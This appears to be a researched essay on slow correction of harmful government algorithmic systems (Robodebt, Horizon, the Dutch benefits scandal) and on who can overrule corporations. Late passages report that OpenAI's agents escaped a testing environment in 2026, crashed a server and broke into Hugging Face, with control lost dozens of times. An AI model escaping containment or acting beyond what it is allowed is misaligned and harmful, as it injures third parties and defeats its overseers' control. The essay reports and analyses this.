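Governments use algorithmic systems to decide who owes them money and whom to investigate, and people who distrust these systems can't go elsewhere, as they could if they distrusted a shop's pricing program. In three well-documented cases, these systems harmed thousands of people for years after somebody inside had warned of the fault: Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Horizon accounting system at the British Post Office, and the childcare benefits scandal in the Netherlands.

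Each case followed much the same pattern. A program produced accusations, or lists of suspects, faster than staff could have. The agency then left the accused to disprove the result, which often required records they had never kept or never had. Officials treated those who succeeded as exceptions. The documents that would have shown the fault, such as bug reports and legal advice, belonged to the agency or its supplier.

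Officials defended the output partly because they had so much to lose by admitting error. A caseworker who misreads one file has only that file to correct, but when a program applies the same bad rule to 400,000 people, conceding one case in principle concedes them all. The agency therefore has far more at stake in a hearing than the person on the other side. This creates a feedback loop, because each month of further decisions adds to the agency's liability and gives officials more reason to hold out.

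### Robodebt and the averaged income

Australian welfare payments depend on what a recipient earns in each fortnight. The welfare agency, the Department of Human Services (DHS), had long compared recipients' declarations with the tax office's yearly figures from employers. Staff followed up about 20,000 of the largest discrepancies a year by checking the file, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, asking the employer for details. In 2015 the government approved a largely automated version, later known as Robodebt, to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, about 14 times as many per year of records. According to the royal commission's overview, in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), a calculation replaced the staff's enquiries. If a recipient did not reply, or only confirmed the yearly total, the system divided that total evenly across the fortnights of the period and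 calculated a debt.

Suppose Mia earned $1,500 a fortnight from July to December, the first half of the Australian financial year, and then lost her job. From January to June she claimed a benefit of $500 a fortnight and truthfully declared no income. Suppose also that the benefit was cut by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above $100 a fortnight. Her employer reports $19,500 for the year, which averages $750 a fortnight over 26 fortnights.

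| | What happened | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight, July–December | $1,500 | $750 |
| Income per fortnight, January–June | $0 | $750 |
| Benefit due per fortnight, January–June | $500 | $175 |
| Benefit due in total | $6,500 | $2,275 |
| Debt | $0 | $4,225 |

A 10% penalty would bring the bill to $4,647.50. The debt arises because averaging moves pay from months when Mia claimed nothing into months when she claimed benefits. If her pay had varied only moderately while she was on benefits, averaging would have made little difference and sometimes favoured her. But her pattern is common. The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* quotes someone who worked full-time for six months, then studied on a student payment, and whose wages were spread over the whole year.

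To clear herself, Mia would need payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had advised keeping them for six months. Her letter would have had no telephone number for the compliance team, because staff had left it out to push people online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact. At that rate, about 520,000 of the planned reviews would have ended without a reply. The government expected the whole package of welfare measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this one, and those savings depended on keeping staff out of the process.

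In November 2014, before the first debt, lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging was not consistent with the legislation. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that the royal commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to DHS at the time. According to SBS, the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, observed that DHS had asked for advice on data matching and never got it, while DSS had such advice and kept it. The substance of the advice still reached ministers, because a minute DHS sent them in February 2015 mentioned that legislation would be needed. By 3 March the cabinet proposal stated that none was required and left out averaging altogether.

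Later challenges failed to stop the scheme because each settled only one person's debt. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, ruled against averaging. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports "numerous" such decisions. The tribunal did not publish first-level rulings and the department did not appeal, so no higher court had to decide the question. According to Neilson's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (2023), the DSS legal team sought advice in September 2017 to justify the practice. The advice it received supported averaging as a last resort but cited no legislation or case law.

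The scheme ended in November 2019, when a Federal Court case forced the government to concede the point. By then it had raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims above 500,000. In 2020 the government settled a class action, reduced to zero every debt based on averaging, and apologised, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024).

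### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Sub-postmasters are self-employed people who run post office branches under contract and must cover certain shortfalls in their accounts. Fujitsu's Horizon computer system kept those accounts from about September 1999. By then, some Fujitsu employees had discovered that it could show losses that had never happened, according to the first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report (2025). The Post Office still maintained that the data were always accurate. Between 2000 and 2013 it used them to prosecute branch staff in England and Wales, while public prosecutors did the same in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

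Courts convicted about 1,000 people across the United Kingdom. Thousands more lost contracts or paid for losses that did not exist. Families told the Post Office that 13 people had killed themselves because of Horizon. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, could not definitively establish the cause but considered the connection a real possibility.

In England and Wales, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer output in a criminal trial to show that the computer was working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, an official body that proposes legal reforms, recommended repealing it. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* strongly criticises that recommendation. The repeal took effect in April 2000, while Horizon was still spreading through the branches. Courts then fell back on a presumption that a computer was operating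 correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Green (2023) explains in *Computer says guilty* that a defendant can rebut this presumption, and that trials could hardly function without presumptions of some kind.

A sub-postmaster might be prosecuted because Horizon shows £10,000 missing from her branch. The prosecution must prove dishonesty, but the court presumes that Horizon is right and that the money is therefore missing. She can rebut this with evidence of a malfunction, but Fujitsu holds the error logs and she does not know which bug to ask about. She has also signed accounts that she could not reconcile. Her lawyer tells her that she will probably go to prison if convicted of theft, but probably not if she pleads guilty to false accounting. If she pleads guilty, nobody examines Horizon, and her conviction makes the system look more reliable to the next court.

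Some defendants fought the charges. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, blamed Horizon at her trial in 2010, and her lawyers repeatedly asked for more data about it. The jury convicted her of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant. A Post Office lawyer wrote afterwards that he hoped the verdict would deter others from attacking the system.

The presumption was only part of the cause. Prosecutors must disclose evidence that helps the defence. If the Post Office had disclosed the bugs, defendants could have rebutted the presumption. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, it relied on the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose. The presumption made those failures easier to hide, since prosecutors did not have to raise the subject themselves.

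In July 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that Fujitsu's expert witness had not told courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office stopped prosecuting that autumn, but convicted sub-postmasters did not see the advice until their appeals in 2020. About 555 claimants had already sued the Post Office and won two judgments in 2019, the second on Horizon's reliability. In 2024 Parliament passed a special act that overturned most of the remaining convictions. The Ministry of Justice has quashed 611 under the act, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026).

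The presumption appears to have survived. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice published *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, a call for evidence on changing the presumption. The ministry warned in a government press release that requiring prosecutors to prove every device reliable could slow down cases, including rape cases that depend on digital evidence. One option was to treat text messages differently from evidence that a program generates. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* was still urging reform later that year. The call for evidence has closed, and the government has apparently published no decision.

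### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, a program helped choose which parents to treat as suspects, but officials, the law and the courts caused most of the harm. The tax office paid childcare benefit in advance and checked the claims later. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the cost, it reclaimed the entire year's benefit. For example, suppose a year's childcare cost €12,000, the benefit covered €10,000, and a parent could document only €11,500 of payments. A proportional rule would have reclaimed about €417, but the tax office would have reclaimed the full €10,000.

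From 2013 the tax office used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and staff checked those with the highest scores. The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch data protection authority ruled unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. Other suspicions came from investigators. In 2014 a fraud team cut off some 300 families because they used the same childminding agency.

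In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax office, wrote in an internal memo that the office had wronged those families and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in October 2020. The national ombudsman also recommended compensation in August 2017. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, abandoned the all-or-nothing rule in October 2019. A parliamentary committee's report of December 2020, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts, and the government resigned the following month. Estimates at the time put the number of wronged parents at about 26,000, but the authorities have since recognised more than 40,000.

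### Years from warning to correction

The table counts from the earliest clear warning inside the agency or its supplier.

| | Robodebt | Horizon | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | More than 400,000 | About 1,000 convicted, over 14,000 compensated | More than 40,000 parents |
| First internal warning | November 2014 | By September 1999 | March 2017 |
| Practice stopped | November 2019 | Autumn 2013 (Post Office prosecutions) | October 2019 |
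| Years from warning to stop | 5 | 14 | 2.6 |
| Past decisions reversed | Mid-2020 | From December 2020 | From December 2020 (general compensation) |
| Years from warning to reversal | 5.5 | 21 | 3.8 |

The Dutch delay looks shorter than it was because it is counted from a warning that came late. Counted from the 2014 fraud operation, it lasted more than five years. For Horizon, the choice of endpoint matters more, because the Post Office kept holding sub-postmasters liable for shortfalls after the prosecutions ended, and the High Court judgment on Horizon's reliability came 20 years after the rollout. In two of the three cases, the warning came before the first wrongful decision, so the time needed to discover the fault cannot explain the delay.

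Nobody can yet say exactly who at the Post Office knew what, and when. Williams has concluded that a number of senior employees knew, or should have known, that Horizon could be wrong, but he has left the evidence for later volumes of his report. In July 2026 he reported that the remaining five volumes were still months from completion (Williams, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, 2026). In mid-November the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's website still listed only the first. The police are waiting for the full report before recommending charges, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026).

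### What automation added

Officials can defend errors for decades even when no software is involved. In May 1983 Spence Galbraith, a senior British public health doctor, urged the health department to withdraw American blood products that might carry AIDS, but the department did not act on his advice. Contaminated blood and blood products infected more than 30,000 people in Britain with HIV or hepatitis C, many of them before his warning. The government did not set up a full compensation scheme until 2024.

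The Windrush scandal resembles Robodebt more closely, although it happened through ordinary paperwork. The Home Office shifted the burden of proof onto people who had lived legally in Britain since childhood by demanding years of documents from them. It had destroyed landing cards that could have helped some of them prove when they arrived. Campaigners described the problem in 2014, and the government apologised in 2018.

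Automation therefore does not seem to have made correction slower, but five cases cannot settle the matter, especially since governments hold inquiries mainly into errors that lasted. In Australia, automation clearly added volume. It also removed the staff who would have noticed the mistake. A compliance officer who telephoned Mia's employer would have learned that she left in December. Replacing officials with AI would remove more such people.

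In the Horizon cases, automation gave the accusations authority. A clerk who kept a false ledger could be cross-examined about it, but because courts presumed that computers worked correctly, the prosecution did not have to call anyone to answer for the software. Thimbleby makes a related point in *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, arguing that computers are so impressive that questioning them in court seems a waste of time.

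Automation can also make correction easier. Because Robodebt had applied one rule to everyone, the government could identify the averaged debts and cancel them together. Horizon's errors were harder to correct because they had led to criminal records, bankruptcies and shop closures, which could not be undone by changing a database. The Justice Gap reports that fixed-sum compensation offers were taking 143 days on average, against a target of 30.

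### Did anyone gain power?

A super-entity would have to gather power, and slow correction alone does not show that a system does so. The government extended Robodebt twice, from three financial years of records to eight, before anyone had properly evaluated it. In 2016 Parliament also removed a six-year limit on recovering welfare debts, which the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended restoring. These changes gave the scheme more authority, but ministers and Parliament granted it, and the money recovered was to go to the national budget. The government later repaid what it had collected and agreed in 2025 to pay victims a further $475 million.

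The Dutch case came closer to a loop in which money from enforcement funds more enforcement. In 2013 the government funded extra fraud checks, expecting the recovered money to pay for them. That gave the office a reason to keep recoveries high, although nobody has shown that recoveries led to larger budgets year after year. The scandal later brought down the government and cost the state billions of euros.

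The Post Office could already prosecute before Horizon existed. Horizon gave it more people to prosecute and brought in money from sub-postmasters, but by 30 September 2026 the redress schemes had paid out about £1.73 billion, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. That is roughly £124,000 per claimant, largely from taxpayers. Fujitsu, by contrast, has kept public contracts and had paid nothing towards redress by the time of The Justice Gap's report. Branches still run on a version of Horizon because it is hard to replace, which gives Fujitsu the bargaining power of an ordinary supplier.

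None of the three practices returned after a court or government ended it, so none meets the test of resistance to correction. The Post Office's habit of defending old convictions has been harder to end. In 2026 it opposed appeals by people convicted with the help of Capture, the software some branches used before Horizon. Flinders reports in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* that the Post Office's chairman replied that other evidence might support those convictions. The government's advisory board on compensation called the Post Office's conflict of interest "blatant".

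### Who could have stopped them earlier

In Australia, officials at the Department of Social Services could have sent their lawyers' advice on the Robodebt scheme to the Department of Human Services in 2014, or asked the government's solicitor for a definitive opinion. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed the February 2015 minute that mentioned the need for legislation, and he could have asked why that need was gone 11 days later. The royal commission found that he allowed cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejects. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 but did not stop the scheme. To help outsiders catch such failures, the commission recommended that the government publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions and consider creating a body with the power to audit them.

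Post Office managers could have acted on sub-postmasters' complaints almost from the start, and Fujitsu could have told the courts about the bugs. Trial judges could have ordered fuller disclosure. The Post Office's board and lawyers could have told every convicted person about the July 2013 advice, which would have brought the appeals forward by as much as seven years. Ministers could also have intervened, because the state owns the company.

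In the Netherlands, the managers who received Palmen's memo could have compensated the families in 2017, and parliament could have softened the law at any time. In 2019 the Council of State dropped the all-or-nothing rule by reinterpreting the existing law, without needing either to act. In a review of its own rulings two years later, it acknowledged that it should have changed course sooner.

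## Who can overrule a corporation

In all three government cases, identifiable officials, judges or ministers could have ended the practice years earlier. Directors, shareholders and, less formally, employees can also overrule a company from inside. Customers and competitors can take away its income, and courts, regulators and governments can give it orders. Each of these groups has sometimes changed what a large company does and sometimes tried and failed.

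### Directors, shareholders and the cost of a campaign

Shareholders elect a company's directors, and the directors appoint and dismiss its chief executive. Directors can therefore change a company's course at a single meeting. In December 2024 Intel's board forced out its chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, who was spending heavily on factories that would make chips for other companies. By the following July his successor had cancelled the plants Gelsinger had planned in Germany and Poland.

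Directors are less independent when the chief executive helps choose them. Berle and Means explained in 1932 why shareholders seldom step in. A founder who owns a whole company also runs it, but as the company grows, it sells shares to more people, until nobody owns enough to have much say and the managers in effect pick the directors who should supervise them. Berle and Means called this the separation of ownership from control. They classed 88 of the 200 largest American companies outside finance as controlled by their managers. At the Pennsylvania Railroad, for example, the largest shareholder owned about a third of 1% of the stock.

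Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and a better chief executive would add 5%, or $500 million. A campaign to replace the directors costs $10 million, and whoever runs it pays for all of it. A shareholder with 0.1% of the shares would gain $500,000 from a successful campaign but lose $9.5 million overall. Only a shareholder with more than 2% would profit, and the existing directors can defend themselves with the company's money.

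A small shareholder can still win a board vote if larger ones vote with it. In 2021 the investment fund Engine No. 1 won three seats on ExxonMobil's board with about 0.02% of the shares, because the big index-fund managers backed some of its candidates. It spent about $12.5 million on the campaign and its stake was worth roughly $40 million, so it is unlikely to have expected the shares alone to repay the cost.

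### Founders with extra votes

No such campaign could succeed at Meta. Its Class A shares, which anyone can buy, carry one vote each. Its Class B shares carry ten, and Mark Zuckerberg controls nearly all of them. In round numbers for 2025:

| | Shares | Votes per share | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg's Class B shares | 0.34 billion | 10 | 3.4 billion |
| Everyone else's shares | 2.2 billion | 1 | 2.2 billion |

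Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes at Meta with about 13% of the shares. Outside shareholders have repeatedly proposed one vote per share, and he has outvoted them each time.

He could sell almost a third of his shares and still hold a majority of the votes. A Class B share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it, so the total stays at 2.54 billion shares while his votes fall. If he keeps x billion shares, he has a majority as long as 10x is greater than 2.54 − x, which means x must be above 0.231.

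Shareholders who cannot outvote a founder can still sell. Meta's share price fell by about three quarters between September 2021 and November 2022, while the company was spending billions of dollars a year on virtual reality. A falling price hurts a company that pays its staff partly in shares. Zuckerberg cut 11,000 jobs that November and promised a "year of efficiency", but kept spending on virtual reality.

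Anthropic, which first sold shares to the public in November 2026, divides these powers differently. Its founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general matters, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). But a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company can appoint and remove four of its seven directors, so the founders can elect only three. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and the law scholar Kevin Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character. He also found no explicit rule requiring the board to decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model.

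### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's structure in 2023 should have made its chief executive easy to remove. A nonprofit governed the company, and its independent directors held no shares. Microsoft had promised or invested about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. On 17 November OpenAI (2023) announced that Sam Altman was leaving because he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Four directors had made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The chief technology officer, Mira Murati, became interim chief executive.

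The board had also removed Greg Brockman as its chairman, and he resigned the same day, as did several senior researchers. Over the weekend investors pressed the board to take Altman back. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and to any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Four days after the dismissal, the board agreed to reinstate Altman, and of its four directors only D'Angelo stayed.

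On French's account of corporate agency, the dismissal was the company's own act, because the body with the authority to decide had decided. The reversal came from people without that authority, so on this account it was not the company protecting itself as a super-entity would.

The staff applied most of the pressure, but their threat to leave was credible because Microsoft had offered them jobs. Microsoft had no vote, and its offer would have had little effect if the staff had been unwilling to leave. Altman gained the most, but he could have done nothing alone, and he did not get his board seat back until the following March. The winner was therefore a coalition of staff and investors that formed around him. The directors could have held out, but they risked losing nearly all the staff. Toner reportedly told executives that even the company's collapse could be consistent with its mission.

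The episode is weaker evidence about whether anyone could have changed OpenAI's direction. The board expected a "seamless transition" under Murati, who already led research, products and safety. Stokel-Walker reports that an outside review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, tried to remove Altman through the courts and failed in May 2026. Toner and McCauley testified that they doubted Altman's truthfulness, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). The jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its founding purpose.

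### How OpenAI's oversight works now

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares. Ten former employees had asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block an earlier plan, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask AGs to block for-profit conversion of ChatGPT maker*. Both attorneys general later allowed a revised plan, subject to conditions.

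Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors. In decisions about safety and security, the directors must consider the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The Foundation must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a material reduction in its own rights.

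The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified during Musk's trial that it had formally requested two delays and met no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the restructuring. The group mainly worries that the Foundation's and the company's boards have almost the same members, so the Foundation's directors largely supervise themselves. Kolter was the only exception for most of the first year. In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee, with only a non-voting seat on the company's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation. His appointment seems to satisfy the condition, reported in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), that within a year two directors serve on the Foundation's board alone.

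The largest test so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the safety committee heard about these events before the break-in. The committee's authority covers development as well as release, but its members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff.

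The new rules would not prevent a repeat of 2023 either. The Foundation could dismiss the company's directors, and the directors could dismiss Altman, but the staff could threaten to leave again, and investors now own most of the shares.

### Staff, customers and competitors

The OpenAI letter worked because the company could not replace 700 specialists in a week. Employees have also used this power to change policy, though managers can reverse the change once the pressure eases. In 2018 about 4,000 people at Google signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. In 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after protests over a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it dropped the pledge on weapons.

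Customers can overrule a company quickly if they can easily buy something else. In April 1985 Coca-Cola replaced its main drink with a sweeter recipe, and after 79 days of complaints it brought the old one back. In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook over hateful posts, but this achieved much less. Facebook had roughly nine million advertisers, and its revenue from July to September was 22% higher than a year earlier. Facebook's users could not put the same pressure on it, because they do not pay to use it.

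Competitors can put pressure on a corporation without a petition or shared cause, because each only has to want its business. TikTok drew so much attention away from Facebook and Instagram that Meta copied its short videos and filled its feeds with posts from strangers. A market leader can resist this pressure, as Google did in search. In 2021 it paid Apple and others $26.3 billion to make its search engine the default on phones and browsers. A new rival would have had to outbid Google without Google's income, and only a court could stop such payments.

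### Break-ups and what followed them

The best-known court victory over a company is the break-up of Standard Oil, which refined most of America's oil by the end of the nineteenth century. Ohio's supreme court ordered the Standard Oil trust to dissolve in 1892, but the group reorganised under New Jersey law and carried on. The federal government sued in 1906, and in 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld an order that split the company into 34 companies. This is strong evidence that the courts could overrule it. Shareholders received shares in all the new companies, so the same people owned every piece at first. The two largest successors merged in 1999 as ExxonMobil.

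The US government sued the telephone company AT&T in 1974 and settled in 1982. In 1984 AT&T gave up its local networks, which became seven regional companies. By 1999 one of the seven had bought two others. It bought AT&T itself in 2005, took its name, and bought another of the regional companies in 2006. But by then customers could choose among mobile and cable companies, so the new AT&T did not regain the old monopoly.

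| Case | Government sued | Outcome | Years from suit to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | November 1906 | Break-up, May 1911 | 4.5 |
| AT&T | November 1974 | Agreed break-up, January 1982 | 7.1 |
| Google, search | October 2020 | Rules on conduct, September 2025 | 4.9 |
| Google, advertising technology | January 2023 | Rules on conduct, September 2026 | 3.6 |
| Meta | December 2020 | Government lost, November 2025 | 4.9 |

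The modern cases have moved about as fast as the old ones. They differ in what the courts were willing to order.

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, and possibly its Android operating system. Mehta refused, but he banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with rivals. He still let Google pay Apple. The order took effect on 3 February 2026, but as of May Google had not had to share any data because officials were still working out the terms, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling* (2026).

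Google has appealed, arguing that it won customers by having the better product and that no evidence shows they would otherwise have chosen a rival. The states that joined the suit have also appealed, seeking a ban on the payments. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes their filing, in which they argue that without a ban Google stays "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct." This describes a feedback loop in which default status brings searches, searches bring profit, and profit buys default status. It is the clearest such loop in any of these cases, and the court has so far weakened it without ending it. Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

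The second Google case concerns the software that sells advertising space on websites. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally tied its ad exchange, AdX, to the program that publishers use to manage their ad space. The government asked her to make Google sell AdX, but in September 2026 she refused, calling a sale "incredibly messy and highly risky", according to National Law Review's *Google Keeps AdX as Court Orders Behavioral Remedies in Ad-Tech Antitrust Case*. Google must instead stop the tying, let rival software bid on equal terms and accept an outside monitor for six years. The government had sought 15 years, according to The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds*.

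Ending one of Google's pricing rules could let publishers keep more of their advertising revenue. The government's expert estimated that AdX's cut would fall from 20% to about 16.6%, according to National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case*. Brinkema's legal reason for not ordering a break-up was that one requires proof that Google's illegal conduct created the monopoly, rather than lawful advantages such as its many advertisers. Critics think she left Google's underlying power intact. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies*, writes that the two Google rulings together change very little. The European Commission may go further, since it has said that only a sale would fix the same conduct, according to Constantin (2026), in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*.

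Meta won its case outright in November 2025, when Judge James Boasberg ruled that it had no monopoly in social networking. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, had sued in 2020 to reverse Facebook's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, neither of which it had opposed at the time. The FTC appealed in January 2026, and the appeal was still pending in October, when MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reported the FTC's latest filing. According to *Meta Tells DC Circ. To Reject FTC Appeal* (Koenig, 2026), Meta argues that competition from TikTok and YouTube means it has no monopoly now.

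### Regulators

Regulators can act faster than courts because a law has already given them the authority. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded 171 similar planes the next day. Later that month it capped Boeing's MAX production at 38 planes a month and kept that limit until October 2025. Boeing had little choice but to comply, since airlines cannot legally fly grounded planes.

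The FTC has had far less success in controlling how Facebook handles personal data. In 2019 it concluded that Facebook had broken the terms of a 2012 privacy settlement, and the company agreed to pay $5 billion, about 7% of that year's revenue, and accept new restrictions. The FTC proposed tightening those restrictions in 2023. Three years later Meta was still contesting the agency's authority to do so, and Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports a lawyer's argument that only the court has jurisdiction over the settlement.

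### Governments and AI companies in 2026

As customers, governments can also overrule a company. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government would accept no restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that allows it to exclude a supplier from military work. In August 2026 a federal court in California struck down a parallel designation, made under another law, as unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

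The designation shows that a state can punish a leading AI company within months. It doesn't show that the state can make the company comply, because Anthropic fought in court and still sold shares to the public in November. Government control over a company is also different from public control. Officials used this power against a company that wanted to limit surveillance, and people who fear surveillance may well prefer the company's position.

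California's dealings with OpenAI show that a state can have formal authority over a company and still miss a serious risk. Its October 2025 agreement gives the attorney general, Rob Bonta, regular meetings with senior managers and advance notice of certain changes. The attack on Hugging Face came nine months later. On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued, alleging that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

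Fines alone would barely affect OpenAI. The complaint names two OpenAI entities and seeks $2,500 from each for every violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The agents carried out more than 17,000 actions. If a court counted each one as a violation by both defendants, the fines would total about $85 million, under 1% of the $10 billion that OpenAI took in during the third quarter of 2026. California also wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and confiscate profits from the alleged misconduct, which could matter much more. No court has ruled on those requests yet.

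### Could anyone have reversed the course?

The table sorts the main cases by asking whose decision could have changed the outcome.

| Case | Who could have reversed the course | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's factories, 2024 | The directors, who did | Working control |
| Boeing's production, 2024 | The regulator, which did | Working control |
| Standard Oil and AT&T | Federal courts and officials, who did after years | Working control, but late |
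| Meta's strategy | Zuckerberg; outsiders only by law or competition | Concentration of power |
| Google's search payments | Google's managers, the courts and Congress | Concentration of power, with partial control |
| Altman's return, 2023 | Microsoft, the staff, Altman, or the directors at great cost | Concentration of power |
| The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic | Defence officials, the president, the courts | Concentration of power, in the government's hands |
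| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | During the attack, apparently no one who understood what was happening | Brief loss of control over programs |

Altman's return is the hardest of these cases to classify. It came close to the pattern in which anyone who changes a company's course is replaced by someone who restores it. OpenAI's board dismissed him as chief executive, then most of the board left and he came back. But a corporation is beyond human control only if this would happen no matter who tried to change its course. Microsoft could have withheld its job offer, and the staff could have declined to sign the letter. Identifiable people made these choices within a few days and got the result they wanted. OpenAI's users, and the public its mission is meant to serve, had no say.

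The July attack is a loss of control in the ordinary sense, because the company's own agents were acting against its wishes without its knowledge. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were temporary losses of control, not 80 separate cyberattacks. Managers continued to direct the company throughout, which is why California could sue it.

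None of the corporate cases meets the strict test of lost control. This is only modest evidence that no company does, because the cases are all famous disputes, and a dispute becomes famous when someone is able to fight the company.

### Control that arrives too late

Defenders of the super-entity claim can reply, with some force, that much of this control exists only on paper. A court that takes six years to correct a company has little control over it if the company has already collected its gains and moved on.

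How much a delay matters depends on how long the advantage would last by itself. Suppose an illegal advantage would fade unaided, halving every h years. A remedy that arrives after T years and works at once then prevents this fraction of the total harm:

fraction prevented = 2^(−T/h)

| Half-life of the advantage | Harm prevented by a remedy after 5 years |
|---|---|
| 15 years | 79% |
| 5 years | 50% |
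| 1 year | 3% |

About half of a country's 20 largest companies drop out of the top 20 within fifteen years. A five-year case can therefore still be mostly effective against a durable monopoly such as Standard Oil, but it comes too late to remove an advantage in a market that changes every year. The slowness of courts also became an argument for a milder remedy against Google. According to Digiday's *Why Google's ad business escaped a breakup*, Brinkema pointed out that advertising technology was changing too quickly to predict and that appeals could delay a sale for years, whereas rules on conduct could take effect within a year.

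Delay may even have decided the Meta case. The FTC complains that Judge Boasberg assessed whether Meta had a monopoly at the time of trial rather than when the agency sued (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*). If the FTC is right, a company can avoid liability by prolonging the case until it no longer has a monopoly. On Boasberg's view, TikTok and YouTube had already restored the competition that the FTC wanted the court to restore.

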